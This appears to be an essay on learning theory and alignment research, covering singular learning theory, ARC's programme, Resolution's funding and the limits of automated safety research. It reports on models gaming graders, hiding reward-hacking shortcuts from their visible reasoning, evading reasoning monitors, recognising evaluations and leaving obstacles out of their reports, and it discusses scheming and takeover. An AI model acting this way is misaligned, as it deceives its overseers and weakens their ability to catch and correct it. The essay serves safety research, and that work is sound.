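| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

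If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned ones would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Much of the 61% drop would then come from the model saying less about its shortcuts rather than mentioning fewer of them. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

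A penalty on discussing shortcuts makes a silent shortcut score better than an open one, and training moves a model towards whatever scores better, so the result doesn't show that the model meant to hide anything. People could predict the direction of the effect from this simple account of what training rewards, though not its size. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had already reported that penalising "bad thoughts" hid a model's intent without stopping most of the misbehaviour, and recommended against such penalties.

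Other training can make models more open. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues first trained models to acknowledge when a hint in the prompt had influenced their answer, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for following hints to wrong answers. Afterwards, 6% of responses followed such a hint without admitting it, compared with 88% for models without the first stage. The details of training clearly mattered here, at least for present-day models. But the models improved by admitting to more of their cheating, so the experiment doesn't show that developers can easily train the cheating away.

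How far bad behaviour spreads is also hard to predict. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* compares two experiments. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it became broadly malicious, recommending violent ways to make money and naming Hitler as its favourite historical figure. In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated on graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary version on alignment tests unrelated to grading. It would still refuse to help with a terrorist plot, for example. But the researchers could get it to do things it otherwise refused to do by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible.

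Hacker Opus seems to aim for good grades. Most current models seem to do the same, according to Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which studies scheming. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he warns that a model with a real long-term objective could behave identically to one that was just cheating on a test. He thinks this ambiguity will become the central problem as companies train models on longer tasks.

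### Predicting when training-gaming wins

A defender of descriptive theory can reply to Christiano that whether training produces a training-gamer is a question about training. Murfet (2024), in *Simple versus Short*, suggests that understanding inductive bias could help answer "how likely is deceptive alignment" (another name for scheming). UK AISI asks which optimisers and architectures make training more likely to produce deceptive behaviour. It also asks whether researchers could define a measurable sign of hidden goals and forecast the scale at which that sign would appear.

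The free energy formula shows roughly what such a forecast involves. Suppose graders make a mistake on one answer in 1,000. An honest model has a loss of 1 on each of those answers, while a training-gamer anticipates the mistakes and has no loss. Suppose also that the training-gamer's learning coefficient is higher by 50, because it has to model the graders as well as the task. The honest solution is then more probable until 0.001n exceeds 50 log n, at about 670,000 samples, after which the training-gamer is more probable. Halving the graders' error rate would only delay the switch until about 1.4 million samples, but with no errors the honest solution would remain more probable however large n became.

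So if graders make any systematic mistakes, the formula eventually favours the training-gamer over the honest model, which fits Christiano's worry well. But a third kind of model could stay mostly honest and learn the graders' particular quirks as exceptions, flattering them on some subjects without aiming at reward in general. Each exception would add to its complexity, so this model would do best when the quirks were few.

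To make a forecast that anyone could rely on, researchers would need to:

- pick out the solutions that count as training-gaming without relying on their behaviour in training, where they look much like honest ones
- measure differences in loss as small as those that graders' mistakes create
- estimate the learning coefficients well enough to rank the solutions, which current estimates for large models can't be trusted to do
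- extend the theory to reinforcement learning, which is where the danger mostly lies

Researchers could then test the theory on models with known flaws. A good first test would be to predict, from the training data alone, that training on insecure code would make a model malicious in general, but that training in flawed environments would make it cheat mainly on graded tasks. The most important prediction would still be about models more capable than any tested.

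A correct forecast might also show that every practical way of training a very capable model leads to training-gaming, in which case developers couldn't avoid it by changing how they train the model. Christiano similarly argues that people may not have good responses to misalignment once they detect it. But developers would at least have the forecast before the model existed, and it could persuade people not to build one.

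### Short programs and simple solutions

Alignment researchers have argued for years about whether a schemer, a model that behaves well only to pass training, is simpler than a model that shares its trainers' aims. They have often measured simplicity by description length, the length of the shortest program that does the job. One argument for expecting schemers is that they need only a short goal, and almost any goal will do, whereas a model that shares its trainers' aims needs a long description of human values. One argument against is that a schemer needs extra machinery, because it has to work out how to behave in training as well as what it really wants.

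On the AXRP podcast, Murfet discussed the best-known exchange on the subject. Christiano and Evan Hubinger reasoned from the biases of idealised distributions over computer programs, which theorists understand better than the biases of gradient descent. Murfet doubts either would call the argument ironclad, but he thinks it was a good reason to run experiments. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected that people who forget how such distributions differ from real training can become overconfident about the danger. Murfet sees some truth on both sides, but he thinks treating inductive bias as roughly a preference for short descriptions is "simply wrong", at least for the Bayesian learning that singular learning theory describes.

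His counterexample in *Simple versus Short* is a computer that sometimes misreads its own instructions. In a simplified version, the computer has a small chance h of misreading a symbol each time it reads it, and the loss is the square of the chance of a wrong answer. If one misreading spoils the answer, that chance is about h and the loss is about h², so the symbol adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient. If the computer instead runs the program three times and takes a majority vote, two runs have to go wrong to spoil the answer. The chance of that is about 3h², so the loss is about 9h⁴ and the symbol adds only 1/4.

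A program with 100 unprotected symbols therefore has a learning coefficient of 50. Suppose running the program three times and counting the votes takes 20 more symbols, which are also unprotected. The coefficient is then 100/4 + 20/2 = 35. The longer program has the lower coefficient, so a Bayesian learner would come to prefer it even though it takes three times as long to run.

The code that Urdshals and colleagues devised ties the learning coefficient to a kind of description length, but it gives the shortest descriptions to the solutions that take up the most volume in a particular model's weight space. The length of a goal's description in English or in a programming language is a poor guide to that volume. This weakens the arguments from description length on both sides.

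It may also lead to new arguments. Some transformers have backup heads, which take over when another attention head stops working, so Murfet thinks real networks may favour redundancy as his computer does. He speculates that reinforcement learning might also favour agents that control their surroundings, because an agent can use a simpler policy once it has made its environment safe for its own mistakes. That would be a new reason to expect power-seeking. Someone could equally speculate that scheming depends on long chains of reasoning that small errors break, which would be a reason to expect less scheming. Nobody has shown that gradient descent has a bias towards error correction.

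### Explaining one model instead of training in general

ARC's programme is meant to work even if training-gaming is unavoidable under ordinary training. It aims to produce a mechanistic explanation of one trained model, something between a proof and a description. The explanation would need to be good enough to estimate how often the model does things that tests would almost never catch.

Suppose an agent leaks a password only when two of its internal signals are on together, and each is on for one input in 10,000. In a million tests, each signal would come on about 100 times, often enough to measure its rate, but the two would probably never coincide. Someone who knew the mechanism and had good reason to think the signals were independent could multiply the rates to estimate one leak in 100 million uses.

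The explanation also has to cover what turns the signals on. If a phrase turned on both signals, the estimate would be far too low wherever people used that phrase. But someone who understood what turns them on could work out the danger before anyone typed the phrase.

Mathematicians and physicists often reason this way. In 1923, G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood estimated without proof how many pairs of primes differ by 2, and their estimate agrees closely with the actual counts. Christiano says that people have eventually explained, at least approximately, nearly every surprising result of a computation in mathematics and physics. Neural networks are the exception. Researchers can measure how often a language model solves a certain type of problem, but they can't derive that rate by analysing how the model works.

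ARC is making two main bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, including the behaviour of a network with trillions of parameters. Christiano thinks this is very likely true. The second is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians have both found and explained thousands of patterns by hand, so perhaps gradient descent, which finds a network's behaviour, can also find the explanation for it. Christiano gives this bet less than even odds.

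Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Counting some smaller benefits too, he thinks its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the bets are wrong, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to 12 months.

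The programme is a long way from explaining large models. Christiano says in the comments that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that explaining the AlgZoo models, a set of tiny networks, would be a huge milestone. Researchers only partly understand one of these models, which has 432 parameters. Christiano wants methods that scale at least as well as training does, and is prepared to abandon any that don't.

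### Training on what a model would do

If ARC succeeds, developers could use its mechanistic estimates in training. An ordinary loss depends only on what a model does on the training data, so a training-gamer can get the same score as an honest model by behaving the same way there. A mechanistic estimate could also cover what the model would do in situations that developers can't stage, so they could penalise bad behaviour in those situations too.

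A commenter asked how the method would handle a chess program that sometimes chose to play badly. Christiano replied that it would never produce the statement that the program wasn't trying. But it would give a lower estimate of the program's chance of winning in those games, because the explanation has to include whatever makes trying affect the result. For an AI agent, people could ask for the probability that investigating its actions would reveal something horribly wrong, and the estimate should jump when the agent starts trying to seize power.

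This wouldn't catch a takeover so well hidden that an investigation would find nothing. Christiano suggests asking instead what people would find if they shut down all the AI systems and investigated at the most revealing moment, but he calls this approach far from bulletproof.

Another commenter asked why a model couldn't learn to game the explanations as well. Christiano answered that a model can choose its outputs to look like an honest model's, whereas a mechanistic loss would depend on how the model was thinking. He added that ARC would check its methods against a schemer that was trying to get a low loss. His answer holds only if the explanations are complete, because a model could hide its plans in any part of its workings that the explanations left out.

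Another objection is that alignment isn't a fact about a model's computation. Whether an action serves someone's purposes depends on what that person wanted, what they had misunderstood and who else is affected, and none of this is in the weights. Even with a perfect explanation of the computation, people would only get answers to the questions they asked. That is a real limit, but it could still be very useful to answer a narrow question, such as whether an agent would disable its monitoring when it believed it was unobserved.

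ARC's approach also depends partly on generalisation. To estimate what a model would do in the world, ARC needs a description of the world, which Christiano expects to come from machine learning too. He therefore accepts that it is fair to describe ARC's work as an attempt to understand and shape generalisation. However, ARC needs its learned hypotheses about the world, rather than a powerful agent's aims, to generalise well. A mistaken hypothesis would still make the estimates wrong, so ARC could also use a theory that predicts what trained networks do with unfamiliar data.

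## Whether the work mainly speeds up AI, and what it takes from other safety research

A commenter on Christiano's essay argued against ARC that if researchers could find greatly compressed explanations of how AI systems achieve cognitive feats, they could probably also make systems that achieve the same feats much more efficiently. The objection applies at least as well to a theory of training. Critics who call descriptive learning theory a distraction also object that even harmless theory uses money, people and time that could have gone to other safety research.

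### How a theory of training could make AI stronger

As developers spend more computing power on a transformer, its loss falls in a regular pattern called a scaling law. A simple version is

L = L₀ + A C^(−α)

where C is the computing power, L₀ is the loss that no amount of computing power would remove, A is a constant, and α is the scaling exponent. If α is 0.05, halving the removable part of the loss takes 2²⁰ times as much computing power, or about a million times. If α were 0.06, it would take about 104,000 times as much, which is a tenth of the cost. Murfet wrote in a forum comment that nobody understood why transformers obey scaling laws, and that a better theory could increase the exponents.

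He also suggested that theory could let people engineer in-context learning into smaller systems, since some experiments had hinted that certain kinds of data produce it. His later work with George Wang is a small step toward this. They changed the data to speed up the formation of the induction circuit, which researchers have connected with in-context learning.

Their method, patterning, could also improve models' capabilities more directly, because the measurement it targets doesn't have to concern safety. A developer could instead choose training data to raise a score on a programming test. Murfet told AXRP that someone who understood how data become structure inside a network could work backward from that knowledge to design better architectures. Urdshals and colleagues studied compression to learn how small a thief could make a stolen model, but a company can use the same knowledge to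 run its own models more cheaply.

The clearest case of descriptive theory strengthening AI is the rule for carrying learning rates over from small models to large ones, which came from neither singular learning theory (SLT) nor computational mechanics. The published SLT experiments on patterning had other aims, and their effects on ability were small and mixed. The 15-target reward model, for example, did slightly better on one benchmark and worse on another. Simplex's experiments mostly read belief states out of models without trying to improve the models. The published work can't settle whether either theory has strengthened AI, because a company that had used one to build a better model might not have told anyone.

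Resolution's founders wrote at its launch that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had affected how deep learning works at the frontier. If so, these groups have probably done little to speed up AI, but they haven't made frontier models much safer either. Resolution wants to have that influence, so their record is a poor guide to what it will do.

### If AI would stall without theory

Murfet compares learning theory to thermodynamics. People built steam engines without thermodynamics, but it advanced the technology once engines had become too big and complex to improve by tinkering. He thinks engineers could build trains without a working theory of heat but probably couldn't build rockets.

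Murfet's argument depends on whether tinkering alone can take AI to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. If it can, theory adds little danger, and working on it may be a risk people have to take. If tinkering would stall before AGI, theory could supply the missing insight, and research on it is probably harmful in expectation. Murfet thought that "we seem to know enough to get to AGI" but not enough to align it.

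On AXRP he said the trade-off is hard to estimate because experiments yield about as much as people put into them, while a single theoretical advance can suddenly explain many experiments. He said his answer could look extremely foolish within six months. He and his colleagues favoured directions that seemed to help alignment more than capabilities, but they had no systematic way to compare the two. He still thought they should try, because it would be extremely embarrassing to face disaster and then learn that a few people thinking hard for a few years could have prevented it.

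The conditional argument leaves out the middle case, in which AI doesn't need theory but theory would still speed it up. If dangerous AI is 36 months away and alignment theorists bring it forward by one month, every other safety project loses about 3% of its remaining time. Good theory could easily make up for that. But if there is also a 5% chance that AI would otherwise have stalled for ten years and that the theorists' work prevents this, the expected loss is another six months. Even a small chance of preventing a stall can therefore matter more than the ordinary speed-up.

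But other people would also be trying to end the stall. If they would have succeeded a year after the alignment theorists, the expected loss is only about 18 days. The loss therefore depends partly on how far ahead of everyone else the theorists would be. A few dozen people probably wouldn't be ten years ahead of the AI industry, but they might be if they were the only ones who knew the relevant mathematics.

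Filan pointed out in the same interview that it also matters whether alignment needs theory. That gives four cases:

| | AI progress needs new theory | AI progress doesn't need new theory |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment needs new theory | Compare how much theory speeds up each | Theory is very valuable |
| Alignment doesn't need new theory | Theory is harmful | Compare how much theory speeds up each |

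Filan joked that if AI progress needed theory and alignment didn't, people would want to erase linear algebra from the world. Murfet leans towards the view that only alignment needs theory. He thinks deep learning worked because it was in some sense easy, and he worries that the people who made it work will assume alignment is the same sort of problem. He said he would value theory less if AI companies' experiments made real progress on the core problems of alignment while AI itself seemed stuck.

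### What recent progress suggests

AI progress does not seem to have stalled. People who expect a plateau often attribute it to a type of reasoning that current systems lack. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to this with unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. According to R&D World, every leading AI system that the ARC Prize Foundation tested at the benchmark's launch scored below 1%, although people could solve all the games. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9% using an adapter built for OpenAI's models that preserved its hidden reasoning between calls. It took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed. The foundation writes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from AI.

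OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits years of research and large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Theory may have been part of that research, but the description sounds much more like engineering at scale than a theoretical breakthrough. Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the next model's safety report, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released externally that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

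This makes it unlikely that a lack of singular learning theory is holding back AI progress. Progress could still stall later, but AI might then do much of the theoretical work itself. In November 2026, people used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Alignment researchers who had held back their own theory might therefore not prolong a stall by much.

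Whether alignment needs theory is harder to judge. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes several researchers who have become more optimistic about current methods. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. One reason for optimism is that language models absorb a good understanding of human values from text. Another is that progress has come in steps, so developers can fix problems in one model before they build the next. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, says they can improve their safeguards incrementally along with their models.

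OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. The model also showed more signs of recognising evaluations and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Fixing each model before building the next works only if developers can see what needs fixing, and these changes make that harder.

Even so, the failure of present methods would not show that theory could do better. Alignment might be held up because companies apply the methods carelessly or nobody has enough time. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits the right-hand column of Filan's table fairly well, but it doesn't determine which row applies. If alignment doesn't need theory either, the question is which field would benefit more from it.

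### Who gains more from a rough theory

Descriptive theories will probably stay rough for a long time, and a rough theory is easier to use for capabilities research than for alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference. A capabilities researcher can usually measure the property that matters, change the training, and measure again. Alignment researchers can't safely wait to see whether a powerful model does something terrible, so they have to rely on proxies such as honesty tests.

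A company could use a doubtful theory as a source of ideas, try twenty of them, and keep the two that lower the loss. It wouldn't matter much that the theory was wrong about the other eighteen. Vaintrob objects in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that singular learning theory's errors may be very large for real networks. That objection would then weaken the case for using the theory in safety work more than the case for using it to improve capabilities.

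Because of the difference in feedback, capabilities researchers also need theory less. They can find most of the same improvements by trial and error, as they have for years, while a safety researcher who can't run the decisive test has few alternatives to theory. Ryan Greenblatt doubted that singular learning theory would be useful for safety, but he thought this kind of understanding would probably help safety more than capabilities.

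Whether the work mainly helps safety or capabilities probably depends on the result. Predicting which models will lose their safety training would mostly help safety, while raising scaling exponents would mostly help capabilities. A theorem linking gradient descent to Bayesian learning would help both. Resolution plans to publish openly and quickly by default, subject to a dual-use review, which checks for results that could do harm as well as good. Its launch announcement doesn't specify who will do the review or what they would hold back. Reviewers will find it easiest to judge results with an obvious application, such as a recipe for choosing data, and hardest to judge the kind of general advance that Murfet described, because even the people who make it may not know for months what it explains.

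### Money and people

At first, the work was too small to take many people or much money from other safety research. Timaeus started in October 2023 with four people and $145,000. By early 2025 it had eight people, with plans for up to 12, and about $2.5 million for the year.

In 2026, Resolution received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Resolution says $108 million is a base amount and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power it needs. The full grant is 64 times Timaeus's 2025 budget, but it isn't for a single year. It funds descriptive learning theory as well as debate, agent foundations and other research, and Resolution has not published a breakdown. The money pays for AI models to help with the research and for small and medium-sized experiments, but not for large training runs.

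Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far, and it confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation. Resolution presents this speed as a sign that philanthropy can now move fast, but it also means that all of Resolution's funding depends on a judgement one funder made quickly.

Resolution's founders expect much more money to reach AI safety from the OpenAI Foundation and from people made rich by Anthropic's stock market listing. If they are right, spending $160 million on theory need not reduce funding for other work by the same amount. Experienced researchers are scarcer than money. At its launch, Resolution aimed to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reports that it was approaching 30 within a couple of months. The founders acknowledge that the field lacks experienced people to start new organisations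 and that their own recruiting may make this worse. They don't plan to train people who still need a lot of mentoring, which could leave fewer openings for newcomers.

How much other safety research loses depends on where the staff come from. Murfet was a pure mathematician, so he would probably otherwise have been proving theorems unrelated to AI. Several others came from UK AISI's Alignment Team, which ran a £30 million alignment research programme, so the government lost people who were already doing similar work.

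Resolution would still be small compared with the companies' own efforts. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time people work on iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's outputs until it behaves better. Even with 80 staff, Resolution would be less than a sixth of that size. An extra person may well add more to an approach with 80 people than to one with 500, provided the smaller approach can work at all. Resolution makes a similar case for staying outside the companies, where its founders think safety research has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical.

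The grant could also be useful if the research fails in an informative way. Resolution says it will look for both solutions and obstacles that show why alignment is hard, and that it can speak out about such obstacles more easily from outside a company. But a failed attempt at a proof is weak evidence that no proof exists. Resolution would probably need an obstacle that people could demonstrate in a real model to persuade anyone to slow down.

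### Whether there is time

A theory can't help with systems that people build before it is ready. In February 2025, Timaeus described more principled alignment techniques as a goal two or more years away, so 2027 at the earliest. Arb Research's review lists when the leaders of several AI companies expect to have fully automated AI research by. The earliest date is mid-2027, and another is March 2028. Resolution's founders also think superintelligence might arrive in the next few years.

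Murfet told AXRP that he used to think of his work as adding a small brick to a wall, so that humanity would reach some piece of understanding decades sooner. He found this harder to believe in once he expected AI to do the same work in 20 seconds for five cents of electricity. The same reasoning poses a problem for alignment theory, because if AI will soon produce the theory almost for free, people might do better to spend the time until then on monitoring and security.

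One reason not to wait until AI can do the theory alone is that it may become dangerous at about the same time. Another is that people will need to know enough to tell a good theory from a bad one. Resolution's approach is to automate as much of the work as it can now, while human researchers choose the direction. Most of the case for spending so much on theory under short timelines therefore depends on whether AI can do alignment research that people can trust.

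### Using theory to check research done by AI

Resolution argues that theory makes automation easier because it gives researchers a second way to catch mistakes. AI agents can propose far more ideas than people can study, so researchers need filters. They can filter ideas with experiments, and also with proofs or even informal arguments that resemble proofs.

Suppose agents produce 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true. An experimental test that passes 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones leaves 90 true claims and 90 false ones, so a claim that passes has a 50% chance of being true. If a theoretical test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, 81 true claims and nine false ones pass both, and a claim that passes both has a 90% chance of being true. If the two tests make exactly the same errors, the second test removes no more false claims and the chance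 stays at 50%.

Some theoretical work is very easy to check. Bowkis and colleagues divide research tasks into crisp ones, where experts agree on what counts as success, and fuzzy ones, where they may not. Proving a stated theorem is crisp, and a program such as Lean can check a suitably written proof without being affected by fatigue or persuasive writing. Deciding what the theorem shows about a real AI system is fuzzy.

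Much work can remain after the well-defined part is done. For example, Lean could confirm the near-trivial safety proof for the bracket checker, but not the assumption that training will succeed. Mistakes in a definition can matter more than mistakes in a proof, because Lean would accept a valid proof about a definition that fits no real system. Resolution acknowledges that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and its founders say that current models lack the research judgement of the best people.

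### Errors that nobody catches

Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, who helped found Resolution, co-wrote the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, so some of the strongest objections to the plan come from people trying to carry it out. Bowkis and colleagues consider a programme in which AI agents and people together estimate the probability that the next, more capable agent is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy that agent, and it helps assess its successor. They argue that even if the agents don't sabotage the work, the assessment could look convincing and be catastrophically wrong.

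Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice. If half of an agent's errors are obvious and half are subtle, reviewers will penalise the obvious ones until they disappear. The agent then makes fewer errors, but reviewers catch almost none of those that remain. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

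Another reason is that people may combine good research badly. Suppose ten papers each find a result that is twice as likely if the next agent is not scheming as if it is. If the results are independent, together they would reduce the chance of scheming from 50% to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten papers share an assumption about how models work that has a 10% chance of being false, and the results are uninformative if it is. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, roughly 50 times higher, although nobody made a mistake in any single paper.

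Research built on a single theory is especially vulnerable to this. If gradient descent differs from Bayesian learning in some important way, many results from singular learning theory could mislead people in the same direction. If researchers also used the theory to decide what to measure, the theoretical and experimental filters would miss some of the same errors.

A good theory could also make evidence easier to combine. Bowkis and colleagues note that this is easier when there is less evidence, and they suggest having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new results that capture its findings. They would score the replacement by how well another agent could use it to predict the original conclusions. A successful theory does much the same thing, as Murfet suggests when he says that one advance can explain many experiments. People could then test a few general claims instead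 of reviewing thousands of papers, but a great deal would depend on those claims being right.

In most sciences, later work would eventually expose the error, but in alignment, developers could deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds it. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to do the fuzzy tasks well the first time, and they see two main ways to achieve this. One is scalable oversight, but existing methods can't yet handle evidence with complicated correlations. The other is to train agents on easier tasks and rely on generalisation, which would require researchers to predict how the agents generalise. The paper lists learning theory as one way of learning to predict this.

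So Resolution would like automation to help produce a theory of generalisation, but trustworthy automation may itself need such a theory. A modest theory might make agents reliable enough to help develop a better one, though people would have to develop the modest theory with tools they can't fully trust. In *The Curve Bends You*, Mowshowitz calls handing alignment to AI close to the worst possible plan, because mistakes get amplified from one step to the next. Resolution's founders say they are not confident that automation will work in time, even if the models aren't scheming.

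### Can models judge a research proposal?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured one of the fuzzy skills that automation needs. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored each one alone from 1 to 5, then revised their scores after discussing disagreements in pairs. Discussion and a filter for strong confidence raised the estimated agreement between researchers from 53% to 68%. The study then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

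The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so this result is barely distinguishable from chance. Two other strong models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near 50%. Baig and colleagues think future models could do as well as people, but warn that the small number of pairs makes it hard to compare models. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) reports a November rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

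Models that can prove famous theorems may therefore still be bad at identifying which safety research is worth doing. This fits Resolution's decision to have people choose the research direction. It also fits Resolution's view that theory is well suited to automation, since models are strongest where a proof checker can verify their work.

However, the benchmark measures agreement with researchers rather than which proposals would have succeeded, and the researchers often disagreed until they had talked. A commenter on the Anthropic Fellows Program's *TASTE* post doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. All the proposals were for empirical work, so the results don't show whether models judge theoretical proposals any better.

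Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment that could test Resolution's main claim more directly. One team would use an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team would try to find them with AI assistance. Researchers could run it on two collections, one that combined theory with experiments and one that contained only experiments. If theory makes automated research easier to check, the second team should catch more of the errors in the collection that includes theory, including errors in assumptions and definitions that no proof checker would detect.
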